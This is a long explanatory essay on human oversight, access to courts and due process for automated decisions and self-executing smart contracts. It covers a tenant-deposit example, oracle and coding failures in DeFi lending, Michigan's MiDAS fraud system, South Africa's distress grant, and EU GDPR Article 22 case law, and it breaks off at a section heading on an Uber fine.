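# Human oversight, access to courts and due process in automated legal decisions and smart-contract disputes

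## What is automated, and where do disputes arise?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions that a person used to settle, such as whether a driver keeps an account on a ride-hailing platform or whether a security deposit is returned to whoever paid it. Some of this software only advises staff, while some acts by itself and the people affected find out afterwards. The law has long had rules about who may check or undo such an outcome, but those rules mostly assume that somebody can undo it. When the software runs on a platform's own computers, somebody usually can. For example, an employee can switch the driver's account back on. But on a blockchain, which is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies with no central master, there may be nobody who can reverse the outcome.

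A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out a transaction automatically once its coded conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine, which dispenses a product without a shopkeeper once the buyer puts in coins and makes a choice.

Suppose a tenant pays a €1,200 deposit into a smart contract, in digital tokens worth one euro each. If a moisture sensor behind the bathroom wall reports damage during the tenancy, the code pays the deposit to the landlord. Otherwise, it returns the deposit to the tenant when the tenancy ends. One evening the sensor reports damage, and the code immediately pays the landlord the full €1,200. The tenant has seen no damage and learns of the payment from a phone notification.

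### How the money moves

A programmer first writes the two branches in a language that people can read, usually Solidity on Ethereum, the blockchain best known for smart contracts. A compiler then turns the text into bytecode, the low-level form that the network's computers run. Ethereum's guide *Deploying smart contracts* explains that the developer puts the program on the network by paying a fee and sending a transaction that contains the bytecode and names no recipient. The program then has its own address and can hold a balance like any other account, but no user controls it. By default, nobody can delete it or reverse a transaction with it, according to the site's developer page *Introduction to smart contracts*, though its developers can include a function that lets someone pause or upgrade it.

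The contract then does nothing until a transaction calls it. By design, it cannot directly check the condition of the bathroom wall, because every computer on the network runs the same code and must reach the same result. If each computer fetched its own outside data, they might get different answers and no longer agree on what the ledger contains. An oracle is a service that solves this by writing outside facts onto the ledger, where every computer reads the same entry. Ethereum's page *Oracles* describes the usual setup, in which a contract on the blockchain receives requests and a separate computer off the blockchain queries the source and sends back the answer. One sample program there accepts an answer once two of three such computers agree on it. This guards against one dishonest or broken computer, but it would not help the tenant, because all three would be relaying data from the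 same sensor.

The oracle's message about damage is a transaction. Computers on the network check its signature and add it to a list of pending transactions. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator, a participant who has put up ether (Ethereum's currency) as a stake, to assemble the next block. That validator runs the transactions, including the one that triggers the deposit contract's code, and the other validators run them again and vote on the result. This moves €1,200 from the contract's balance to the landlord's.

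Reversing a payment soon becomes very expensive. Validators vote on checkpoints about every six and a half minutes, the time allotted for 32 blocks, and a block becomes final once two-thirds of all staked ether has backed the checkpoints around it. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, an attacker would have to sacrifice at least a third of all staked ether to revert a final block. Nobody will do that over a deposit, so the practical way to return the money is a second payment, which normally needs the landlord's signature.

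### Facts, decision, enforcement

The deposit contract uses a sensor to find the facts, code to decide what follows from them, and an automatic transfer to enforce the result. In *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, Raskin (2017) argued that a court does the same work. It takes facts as inputs, runs them through conditional rules and has somebody enforce the output, so that "the judge is nothing more than a computer". The comparison works well for a vending machine, where the only fact is whether the coin is good, but less well for a damp bathroom wall. The sensor measures moisture, and someone has to decide whether the moisture amounts to damage and whether the tenant caused it. The programmer decided both in advance, for every case, by writing a threshold into the code.

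The three jobs can also be split between people and code. A human inspector could report on the wall and leave the rest to the code, or a court could give a ruling that an oracle passes to the contract, which then only makes the payment. Much of the argument about automation is about which of the three jobs a person should keep.

How the system reaches a decision also matters. The deposit contract follows fixed rules that someone wrote down. The same input always gives the same output, and an expert can read the code to see why the money moved. Developers of a machine-learning system instead run a training procedure on past examples, such as thousands of photographs of walls that surveyors have marked as sound or damaged. This produces a model that scores new photographs, and somebody picks the score that counts as damage. Such a model can work exactly as its developers intended and still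 be wrong about a particular wall, and the tenant can rarely find out why by reading its internal numbers. Smart contracts normally follow fixed rules. Lord Hamblen, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, remarks that for some people they are neither smart nor contracts, since they only check whether a given state has occurred and trigger an action (Hamblen, in *Smart Contracts*). But a machine-learning model can serve as the oracle, and a payment can then be wrong because of the fixed rules, the model, or both.

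Raskin also distinguishes "weak" smart contracts, which a court can alter fairly easily after they have run, from "strong" ones, which are prohibitively difficult or expensive to alter. The driver's account is at the weak end. The deposit payment is near the strong end if only the ledger is considered, but the landlord has an address and a bank account, so a court order could still be enforced against them.

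### When a program is also a contract

Many smart contracts have no legal agreement behind them. *Smart contracts*, a project page from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, lists games and online gambling programs as examples of what they can run. It reserves the term "smart legal contract" for a legally binding agreement in which a smart contract defines or performs some or all of the obligations.

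Hamblen describes three models of smart contract. In the external model, the whole agreement is in ordinary language and the code only performs parts of it. In the internal model, some of the terms are in code, and in the third model, all of them are. If a tenant signed a written lease and the code only handles the deposit, a judge can compare the payment with the lease. If the whole agreement is in code, the tenant has to argue about what the code meant, which is a more unusual task. The Law Commission concluded in 2021 that English law could accommodate smart legal contracts without new legislation, and Hamblen agrees that even a contract written only in code can bind the parties.

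### What can go wrong with the deposit

The simplest disputes are over wrong data. For example, steam from a long shower might reach the sensor and cause a false reading, which the code then processes correctly. The same problem has occurred with far larger sums. Moonwell is a lending service built from smart contracts. Borrowers pledge one token to borrow another, and an oracle prices the pledged token. In November 2025, its oracle priced a single token at about $5.8 billion. Within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*, someone had used the error to borrow huge amounts and cash out.

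In a coding error, the facts are right but the program mishandles them. The programmer might have meant to deduct the cost of the repair but left out that step, so an €80 repair costs the tenant €1,200. The DeFi protocol Moonwell had such an error in February 2026. New code valued a token by its exchange rate against ether but didn't convert the result into dollars, which gave a price of $1.12. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reported that the system sold off 1,096 tokens of borrowers' collateral and was left with about $1.8 million in bad debt. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had co-written the change, and the OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case as *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026).

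The same failure can count as both bad data and bad code. On March 10, 2026, an automated agent updated a setting in the price oracle of Aave, another lending service, and the oracle began to report one exchange rate about 2.85% too low. This triggered roughly $26.6 million of forced sales, according to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*. Two settings that depended on each other no longer matched, and because of this configuration error the oracle gave the lending contract false data. For a borrower who wants compensation, whether the failure is treated as a data error or a configuration error may determine whom to pursue.

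Code can also work as its programmer intended and still depart from what the parties agreed, as when the lease refers to "damage beyond ordinary wear" but the code tests for "moisture above 70%". Hamblen notes that some clauses, such as a promise to use "reasonable endeavours", are hard to translate into code unless someone lists in advance every act that would count.

The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) gives a less obvious example. Bob's code is supposed to send Alice 10 ether a week, but an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language makes it send five in the third week. If code means whatever it does when it runs, then it performed correctly by definition and Alice has no complaint. The Commission therefore proposed asking what a "reasonable coder" would have taken the code to instruct. This seems right to me in logic as well as law, because an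 execution can only be a mistake if the code has a meaning apart from what it does.

Mistake and fraud depend on what people knew. The tenant may have believed that the deposit was refundable whatever the sensor reported. Anyone could have inspected the code, but raw transaction data is so hard to read that users often approve things they do not understand. Ethereum's beginners' page, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, calls this "blind signing". In a case of fraud, the landlord may have poured water on the sensor. The ledger shows the same payment either way. Hamblen illustrates mistake with an English case of 1864 about cotton due from Bombay on a ship called Peerless. Two ships had that name, the buyer and seller each had a different one in mind, and the court found for the buyer, who had refused to pay. A smart contract would probably have paid for the cotton when the first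 Peerless docked.

Finally, a term may be unlawful even if the data are true, the code is sound and both parties are well informed. If local tenancy law lets a landlord keep only the proven cost of repairs, a clause that forfeits the whole deposit at the first sign of damp breaks that law, whether it is written on paper or in Solidity. Raskin describes how Richard Carlile, a British bookseller, sold banned works through a machine with a dial to keep the Crown from proving that any particular person had sold them. The Crown still secured convictions against Carlile and an employee.

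### Where people come in

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The deposit contract could work this way if two of the tenant, the landlord and an independent inspector had to sign before it released the money. Programmers call this a multisig contract, and it is a common way to guard large sums. The sensor's report would then prompt the inspector to visit, and the money would stay in the contract until two of the three had signed.

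With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, but the person may not react in time. An attacker needed 30 seconds to exploit Moonwell's false price. LlamaRisk noticed the abnormal sales on Aave within minutes, which is quick for people, but the sales were already under way. Someone watching the deposit contract could do little unless the code imposed a delay before payment.

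Human review takes place after the machine has produced an outcome. A person with the power to change the outcome examines it, usually within the organisation that made it. If a letting agency runs the deposit contract, the tenant might write to the agency and ask for an employee to look at the wall. Recourse to a court is the right to bring the dispute before an independent judge who can give a binding remedy.

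The last two are easy to confuse because both have a person review a machine's output. But the agency's employee works for a business with an interest in the answer and will ordinarily apply the agency's own rules. A judge has to give the tenant due process, meaning notice, a hearing, an impartial decision-maker and reasons. The judge can also hold that the agency's rule is unlawful and order the landlord to pay, which the employee cannot do. Review by the employee is quicker and cheaper, though, and with €1,200 at stake that may be reason enough to choose it.

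The aftermath of the Aave incident shows how much redress can depend on the organisation's willingness to provide it. According to the first *Post-Mortem* on Aave's forum, the traders who carried out the forced sales had collected about 499 ether, so part of the borrowers' loss had gone to strangers. *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (TokenLogic, 2026) proposed that Aave's governing body refund the holders of 34 accounts with a new payment of 512.19 ether. The proposal was prompt and apparently generous, but it was a request to the organisation that ran the system, and a refusal would have left the borrowers to seek a remedy elsewhere.

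### "Code is law"

Some supporters of smart contracts think that no such remedy should exist. Their slogan, "code is law", comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who meant something different by it. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) argued that software and hardware regulate behaviour online because they set the terms on which people can act there. The internet's basic protocols carry data without identifying the sender. This protects anonymous speech but also makes wrongdoers harder to trace, and different protocols would change both. Lessig concluded that because people write the code, the public should have a say in it and should test it against constitutional values, as it tests legislation. Someone also chose the moisture threshold in the deposit contract, and it governs the tenant much as a legal rule would.

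The later claim is that whatever the code permits is lawful. A serious argument for it is that code gives the same result every time, while two judges may read the same contract differently. Sillanpää (2020), in *Freedom to (Smart) Contract*, rejects the position but reports its advocates' other reasons: lower costs, protection of the parties' own choices from unpredictable judges, and a network that nobody can bribe or threaten. The legal scholar Alexander Savelyev went further and described smart contracts as a technological alternative to the whole legal system (quoted in *Smart Contracts in the New Era of Contract Law*, 2020). Litigants have since pleaded "code is law" as a defence.

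In *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes argue that code is not law. They draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, for whom a rule is legally valid only if it traces back to a source that the legal system recognises, such as a statute. Code does not derive from such a source. It determines what users can do and records what they did, but it doesn't establish whether they were entitled to do it. The law can give code legal effect, for instance when two parties agree by contract that execution will count as proper performance.

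The slogan comes closest to being true in that last case. Two experienced traders who have read the code and agreed to accept whatever it does have a weak complaint if they dislike the result. Even so, it is their agreement that binds them, and a court can ask whether one of them obtained it by fraud. The slogan fits the tenant's case less well. Paying a deposit into the contract is not obviously consent to be bound by a false sensor reading, and if tenancy law forbids the forfeiture, the tenant's consent would not make it lawful.

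## Why should a person or a court be able to review an automated decision?

If steam from a shower set off the sensor, the tenant has lost €1,200 because of a mistake that anyone who looked at the wall could have caught. The most obvious argument for letting someone review automated decisions is that they can correct such mistakes. Defenders of review also argue that no programmer foresees every case, that people need to know the reasons for a decision before they can object to it, that somebody should answer for the outcome, and that leaving a person's fate to a machine is disrespectful. These arguments differ in strength, and two government systems that went badly wrong are good tests of them.

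### Michigan's fraud detector

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. Many of the mismatches were innocent. The software spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, so someone who earned well in January and lost the job in February could appear to have hidden income in March. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If no answer came within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud, and no employee had to approve it. The state demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

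The agency later re-examined 22,427 of the cases that MiDAS had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. A larger review of 40,195 such cases found that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The lower error rate is some evidence in favour of human involvement, but staff may have handled different kinds of case, and 44% is still very high. Checking even twenty files at random would have shown that something was wrong.

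The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015. Seven years later, in 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state settled for $20 million that year.

### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults with little or no income. People apply online, and software checks their details against government databases and bank records. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria found much of this system unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The judge, Twala (2025), found that the databases were out of date, so people stayed on the tax or unemployment-insurance records after they had stopped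 earning. The bank check counted every deposit as income, so money that an applicant was only holding for a relative could push the month's total over the limit of R624.

An applicant could easily have explained such a deposit to a person. The regulations allowed appeals to an independent tribunal, but appellants could not submit anything they had left out of the original application, and the online form had no place for extra documents. A reviewer who works from the same wrong data will usually reach the same wrong answer. When the case went to a higher court, the grant's challengers cited a 33% error rate in the databases and the rejection of 99% of appeals, which they called a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026). These figures, like the 35% rate of false rejections that they put to Twala, come from the challengers, but the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

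It is uncertain how many people the automated checks excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The lower limit probably accounts for part of the drop in successful applicants, which the legal scholar Gaffley attributes to the digital process.

Twala's order changed the rules for everyone, but Twala did not hold that a person must decide each application. According to Daily Maverick's *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional* (2025), the order struck down the database checks and defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. An official reviewing one file could not have done that. Twala also found that the state persisted with the bank check to reduce the cost of the grant. An organisation that saves money through its errors is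 a poor judge of them, which is a reason to let applicants go to court as well as ask the agency for a second look.

The National Treasury had defended the checks as a necessary safeguard against fraud in a very large scheme. On 25 August 2026, the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's appeal and reserved judgment, so Twala's findings may be overturned. The government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

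### Rules hidden in code

Counting every deposit as income was a policy decision, but it was built into a technical check. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) had described the general problem. American agencies traditionally make rules in public, after people have had a chance to comment, and then apply them to individuals, who get notice and a hearing. Software does both at once. A programmer who translates a regulation into code may change its meaning, and the new rule then applies to everyone without public comment. Colorado's benefits system, one of Citron's examples, contained more than 900 incorrect rules.

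Citron doubted that traditional hearings could fix this, because a claimant and a hearing officer who see only the software's output have little to argue about. *Technological Due Process* therefore proposes that officials investigate the system themselves, as a kind of quality control, and that the encoded rules be made more transparent. Citron expected this approach to replace the contest between two parties only partly.

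A person or a court needs to know the reasons for an automated decision to review it. A message that reads "damage detected" gives a tenant nothing specific to dispute. If it also included the moisture reading, the threshold and the time, the tenant could point out that someone was showering at the time.

The stated reasons also have to be the ones that decided the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which was supposed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs or revises the draft, and if the referee disagrees with it, the department investigates the discrepancy. Signing is easier, and a claimant reading the ruling cannot tell whether the referee weighed the evidence or just accepted the draft.

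A signature at least identifies someone accountable. If the deposit contract pays out wrongly, the landlord might blame the oracle's operator, who might blame the maker of the sensor. A court can end the argument by ordering one of them to pay.

### Huq's case for better machines

Huq (2020) makes the most thorough argument against a right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision*, which considers machine-learning tools that governments use for large numbers of similar decisions. Huq discusses the sympathetic case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check and lost her chance of housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

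Huq replies that reviewers also overturn correct decisions, so one rescued applicant does not show that review reduces errors overall. In studies of probation officers, overriding a risk score made predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found wider racial disparities as well. A study of domestic-violence arraignments estimated that relying on machine forecasts could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%.

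Huq thinks that review would go wrong even if it were limited to people who received an unfavourable decision, because those who appeal will tend to have money or education, and some will have bad claims but persuasive stories. Where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, anything else an applicant wants to add will rarely matter. If the software lacks important information, Huq would rather have the agency fix the problem for everyone than pay staff to correct the results one by one.

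Huq also doesn't accept that a human decision is more respectful. A welfare applicant may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger scrutinize their flaws than to get a result from software, and most defendants find the criminal courts about as baffling as an algorithm. Huq suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker may be a habit that our children won't share.

Much of this is persuasive, but most of Huq's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A reviewer cannot look up whether a prediction will come true, and statistics often predict better than intuition. The disputes in Michigan and South Africa and the one about the bathroom wall were over things that had already happened, and a person could telephone the employer or inspect the wall. Huq's point about closed lists of facts also fails if the software measures the wrong fact. In South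 Africa, the legal test was based on income, but the bank check measured deposits.

Huq's preference for fixing the whole system fits MiDAS well, since a small audit in 2013 would have done more good than thousands of appeals. But somebody has to make the agency fix its system, and Huq acknowledges that agencies may have financial reasons to leave their records uncorrected. Huq's proposed solution is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. So Huq objects to having a person decide each case again, but not to letting people go to court.

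Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want both system-wide regulation and an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. Given what happened in Michigan and South Africa, this seems the safer design, because individual complaints can reveal a fault that the institution does not want to find. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the inference that machines will decide better because people decide badly, and argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. That objection is stronger in a dispute over child custody than in one over a damp wall. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should find other ways to protect human agency.

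### What is a review worth?

American courts already weigh the benefits of extra procedure against the burden it places on the government. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge argued that the government should have held a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed. It considered how much the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake and how far another safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. Eldridge could submit written evidence beforehand and have a full hearing afterwards, and he would receive the missed benefits if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients may have nothing to live on while they wait.

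A simplified version of the test fits on one line. Review pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review.

Suppose that 8% of the payouts from deposit contracts are wrong, that a reviewer catches 75% of the errors, that each error costs €1,200 and that a review costs €40. The expected gain is 0.08 × 0.75 × €1,200 = €72 per case, or €32 after paying for the review. Other things equal, review stops being worthwhile if the error rate falls below about 4.4% or if the reviewer catches fewer than about 42% of the errors. If an appeal excludes new evidence, as in South Africa, the share caught may be close to zero, in which case even a cheap review costs more than it saves.

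The same calculation can account for Huq's main objection. The €72 assumes that the reviewer never reverses a correct outcome. If the reviewer wrongly reversed 2.9% of the correct payouts, at €1,200 each, those errors would cancel out the remaining €32.

The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. A wrong payout moves €1,200 from the tenant to the landlord without destroying it, so an economist who counted only total wealth would find a much smaller loss. Under the law, the loss is the full €1,200 because the money belongs to the tenant. That sum may also be a month's rent for the tenant but matter little to a landlord with fifty flats.

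Software errors also tend to repeat. If the moisture threshold is too low, a single review may expose a fault in every deposit contract that uses it, and that review is worth far more than €72. The formula also leaves out the value of an explanation or a chance to be heard. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Huq quotes, observed in 1976 that the Court in *Mathews* treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure.

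### The right to a court

In Europe, the right to go to court does not depend on whether the benefit in a particular case would justify the expense. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal when a person's civil rights or obligations are in dispute. It does not expressly mention a right to start a case. In *Golder v. United Kingdom* (1975), the Home Secretary had refused to let a prisoner, Sidney Golder, consult a solicitor about suing a prison officer for libel. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 6 includes access to a court, because otherwise a state could abolish its civil courts without breaching the article. States may regulate access, for example with time limits, as long as they leave the essence of the right intact.

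Four years later, *Airey v. Ireland* concerned a financial obstacle. Johanna Airey was legally free to seek a judicial separation from her husband, but she could not afford a lawyer and the procedure was too complicated to manage alone. The Court found a violation because Convention rights must be "practical and effective". Ireland could choose how to comply, for example by providing legal aid or simplifying the procedure. A dispute over a €1,200 deposit needs the simpler procedure, because it makes no sense to spend €3,000 on a lawyer to recover the money.

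Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated the right to an effective remedy before a tribunal, with legal aid for those who need it to access the courts. It applies only where EU law does, which includes data protection and much of consumer law but not every landlord-tenant dispute.

Neither article requires a person to make the original decision. The European Court of Human Rights has long accepted that a body without a judge's independence may decide first, if a court with full power over the facts and the law can then review the decision. On that reasoning, a machine could also make the first decision. People can also agree in advance, within limits, to have their disputes decided outside court.

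### When no official is involved

The US guarantee of due process mainly restrains the state rather than private parties such as landlords, which limits its use in smart-contract disputes.

In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that the state had to give Margarita Fuentes notice and a hearing before seizing a stove and a stereo she had bought on instalments. She still owed about $200 when she and the seller fell out over repairs to the stove. The seller filled in a form at a Florida court, a clerk stamped it, and a sheriff's deputy took the goods before anyone had heard Fuentes's side.

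After a city marshal evicted Shirley Brooks, a storage company holding her belongings threatened to sell them unless she paid charges that she disputed. New York law allowed such a sale without a hearing. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Brooks had no due process claim against the company because the state had permitted the sale but taken no part in it.

The deposit contract is much closer to *Flagg Bros.* The seller in *Fuentes* needed a sheriff, whose involvement made the Constitution apply, but a landlord whose code moves the money needs no official. Automation can therefore remove a constitutional protection without any change in the law, because the creditor no longer has to ask the state for help. The Constitution would still apply if a public housing authority ran the contract, since the authority is part of the state.

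Sillanpää argues that due process should apply even to private contracts, because the freedom to make them is a power that the state delegates and backs with its own authority. This argument works well for a contract that one party asks a court to enforce, but less well for code that enforces itself. If the code has already paid a landlord, for example, the landlord doesn't have to ask the state for anything, and the tenant has to sue.

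The tenant can still rely on ordinary private law, such as the lease or a statute on deposits. *Flagg Bros.* removed only the constitutional claim, and the Court noted that New York law gave Brooks other remedies. *Smart Contracts and Automation of Private Relationships* (2021) proposes that the legal limits on enforcing a traditional contract should apply equally to a smart one. It considers a lease that locks the door when the rent is late, and a device that stops a car from starting after a missed loan payment. Under this proposal, if the law requires notice or a court order before a landlord shuts a tenant out, the code must not lock the door until that requirement is met.

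The chapter does not treat automated self-help as unlawful in itself, since cheaper enforcement may lower prices for customers who pay on time. It is stricter where a fundamental right such as housing is at stake. This distinction seems sensible, because a refund can make up for most of the harm from a wrongly paid deposit but not for a night on the street. A legislature can go further and require private businesses to offer human review, as the EU has done for some automated decisions in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

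## When does EU data protection law forbid a decision made by a machine alone?

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that use personal data in the EU. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions, and an organisation that relies on one must usually let the person ask for a human to review the outcome.

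In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on EU law, agreed with national regulators that Article 22 is a ban. An organisation therefore has to comply whether or not anyone has objected. This had been argued over for years because the article uses the word "right". If that meant only a right to object, an organisation could let software decide until somebody complained. The ruling matters because many people don't know about the rule. In Dutch survey research from April 2026, nearly two in five residents were unaware that they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

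### What the ban covers

The ban applies when software alone makes a decision about a person and the effect is serious enough. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples: software that refuses an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involvement. The software doesn't have to be AI. A simple rule that blocks every driver whose rating falls below a set number can also break Article 22.

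Under the national regulators' joint guidelines of 2018, a company can't avoid the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve". Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same standard to Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

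A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or refusing a benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define, but it clearly includes losing one's income and usually excludes seeing one advertisement instead of another. In 2021, an Amsterdam court held that the ride-hailing company Ola had made automated decisions covered by Article 22 when its software deducted money from drivers' earnings, because the deductions affected what the drivers were owed under their contracts. Because the sums were modest, the ruling is a helpful precedent for a tenant who has lost a deposit.

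The lower limit of what counts as a significant effect is still unsettled. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (November 2025) reported a new case from Austria, in which a consumer association is suing the online shop Universal Versand. The shop's software refuses to let some customers pay later or in instalments because of their credit rating. Those customers can presumably still buy the goods by paying at once, so the Court will have to decide whether losing a convenient way to pay is significant.

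### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Many automated outcomes involve two organisations. The German company SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A bank refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

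If that argument had succeeded, Article 22 would have left a large gap in protection, because the duty to explain the score would have fallen on the bank, which lacked the information to do so, rather than on SCHUFA, which had it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

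The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The ruling probably covers a bank whose loan officer always follows the score, but not one that treats the score as one factor among several and often lends to people with low scores. The test therefore depends on what staff do with a score rather than on who signs the letter. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* suggests applying it to a pending Bulgarian case about an expert report that software helped to produce. If a judge relies strongly on the software's result, the expert's signature is weak evidence that a human made the decision.

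Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 more often. PPC Land lists an Austrian ruling of September 2025 against automated credit-scoring indicators, a German order of November 2025 requiring SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and a Berlin judgment of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### The three exceptions

An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Further restrictions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

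Businesses would most like to use the contract exception, but it applies only when the automated decision is necessary for a contract. The regulators' guidelines treat automation as unnecessary if an effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. They say it may be necessary, for example, when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and needs a shortlist. In a 2023 case against Meta about a neighbouring article of the GDPR, the Court of Justice ruled that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative.

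A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards. In the SCHUFA case, the Court expressed serious doubts about whether the German statute on credit scoring met the GDPR's requirements, but left the German court to decide.

Consent must be explicit and freely given, and the person can withdraw it. It is doubtful whether someone has consented freely if refusing means going without a job or a flat.

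An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least provide human intervention on request and let the person give their point of view and contest the decision. This human review happens after the decision, and it protects people less than the human involvement in making the decision that Article 22 otherwise requires.

Article 22 does not require an independent reviewer, but other articles of the GDPR give people the right to go to court when an organisation breaks the regulation and to claim compensation for the harm.

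### How much must the organisation explain?

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. In 2017, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued that this phrase required only a general description of the system. A right to an explanation of the individual decision appears in the preamble, which is not binding, but lawmakers left it out of the articles.

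The Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how the operator refused the contract to an Austrian customer, CK, after she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. She obtained a ruling that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, thought the company had already told her enough.

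The Court held in case C-203/22 that CK could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For example, a letting agency could tell our tenant that the sensor read 78%, that the contract pays the landlord above 70%, and that a reading of 69% would have left the deposit where it was. This takes one sentence when the rule is fixed, but when a machine-learning model weighs hundreds of features of a photograph, it is much harder to find a change that both reflects the model accurately and is useful to the tenant.

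Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets, but the Court held that a company cannot simply withhold information on that ground. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't require that trade secrets always take priority.

A Bulgarian court has sought similar answers under other laws. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes the case, *Yettel* (C-806/24), in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills and the customer objected to how the company's system had calculated them. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the seventeen questions that the Sofia District Court sent to the Court of Justice in November 2024. They include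 whether a court can demand the source code, whether a judge can review an automated bill, and whether a customer should pay legal costs if the company explained its calculation only after suing. The questions rely on consumer law and on a right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act, and none cites Article 22.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have published an answer to them. The Sofia court sent a second reference in the same dispute in July 2025, and the Court rejected it that December as manifestly inadmissible, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). The reference gave too little information about why the Sofia court needed an answer and how EU law related to the Bulgarian rules. So *Yettel* has not yet added anything to the law on automated decisions. The customer may not need an answer, since a judge hearing a claim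 for an unpaid bill can ordinarily make the company prove the amount.

### The Uber fine

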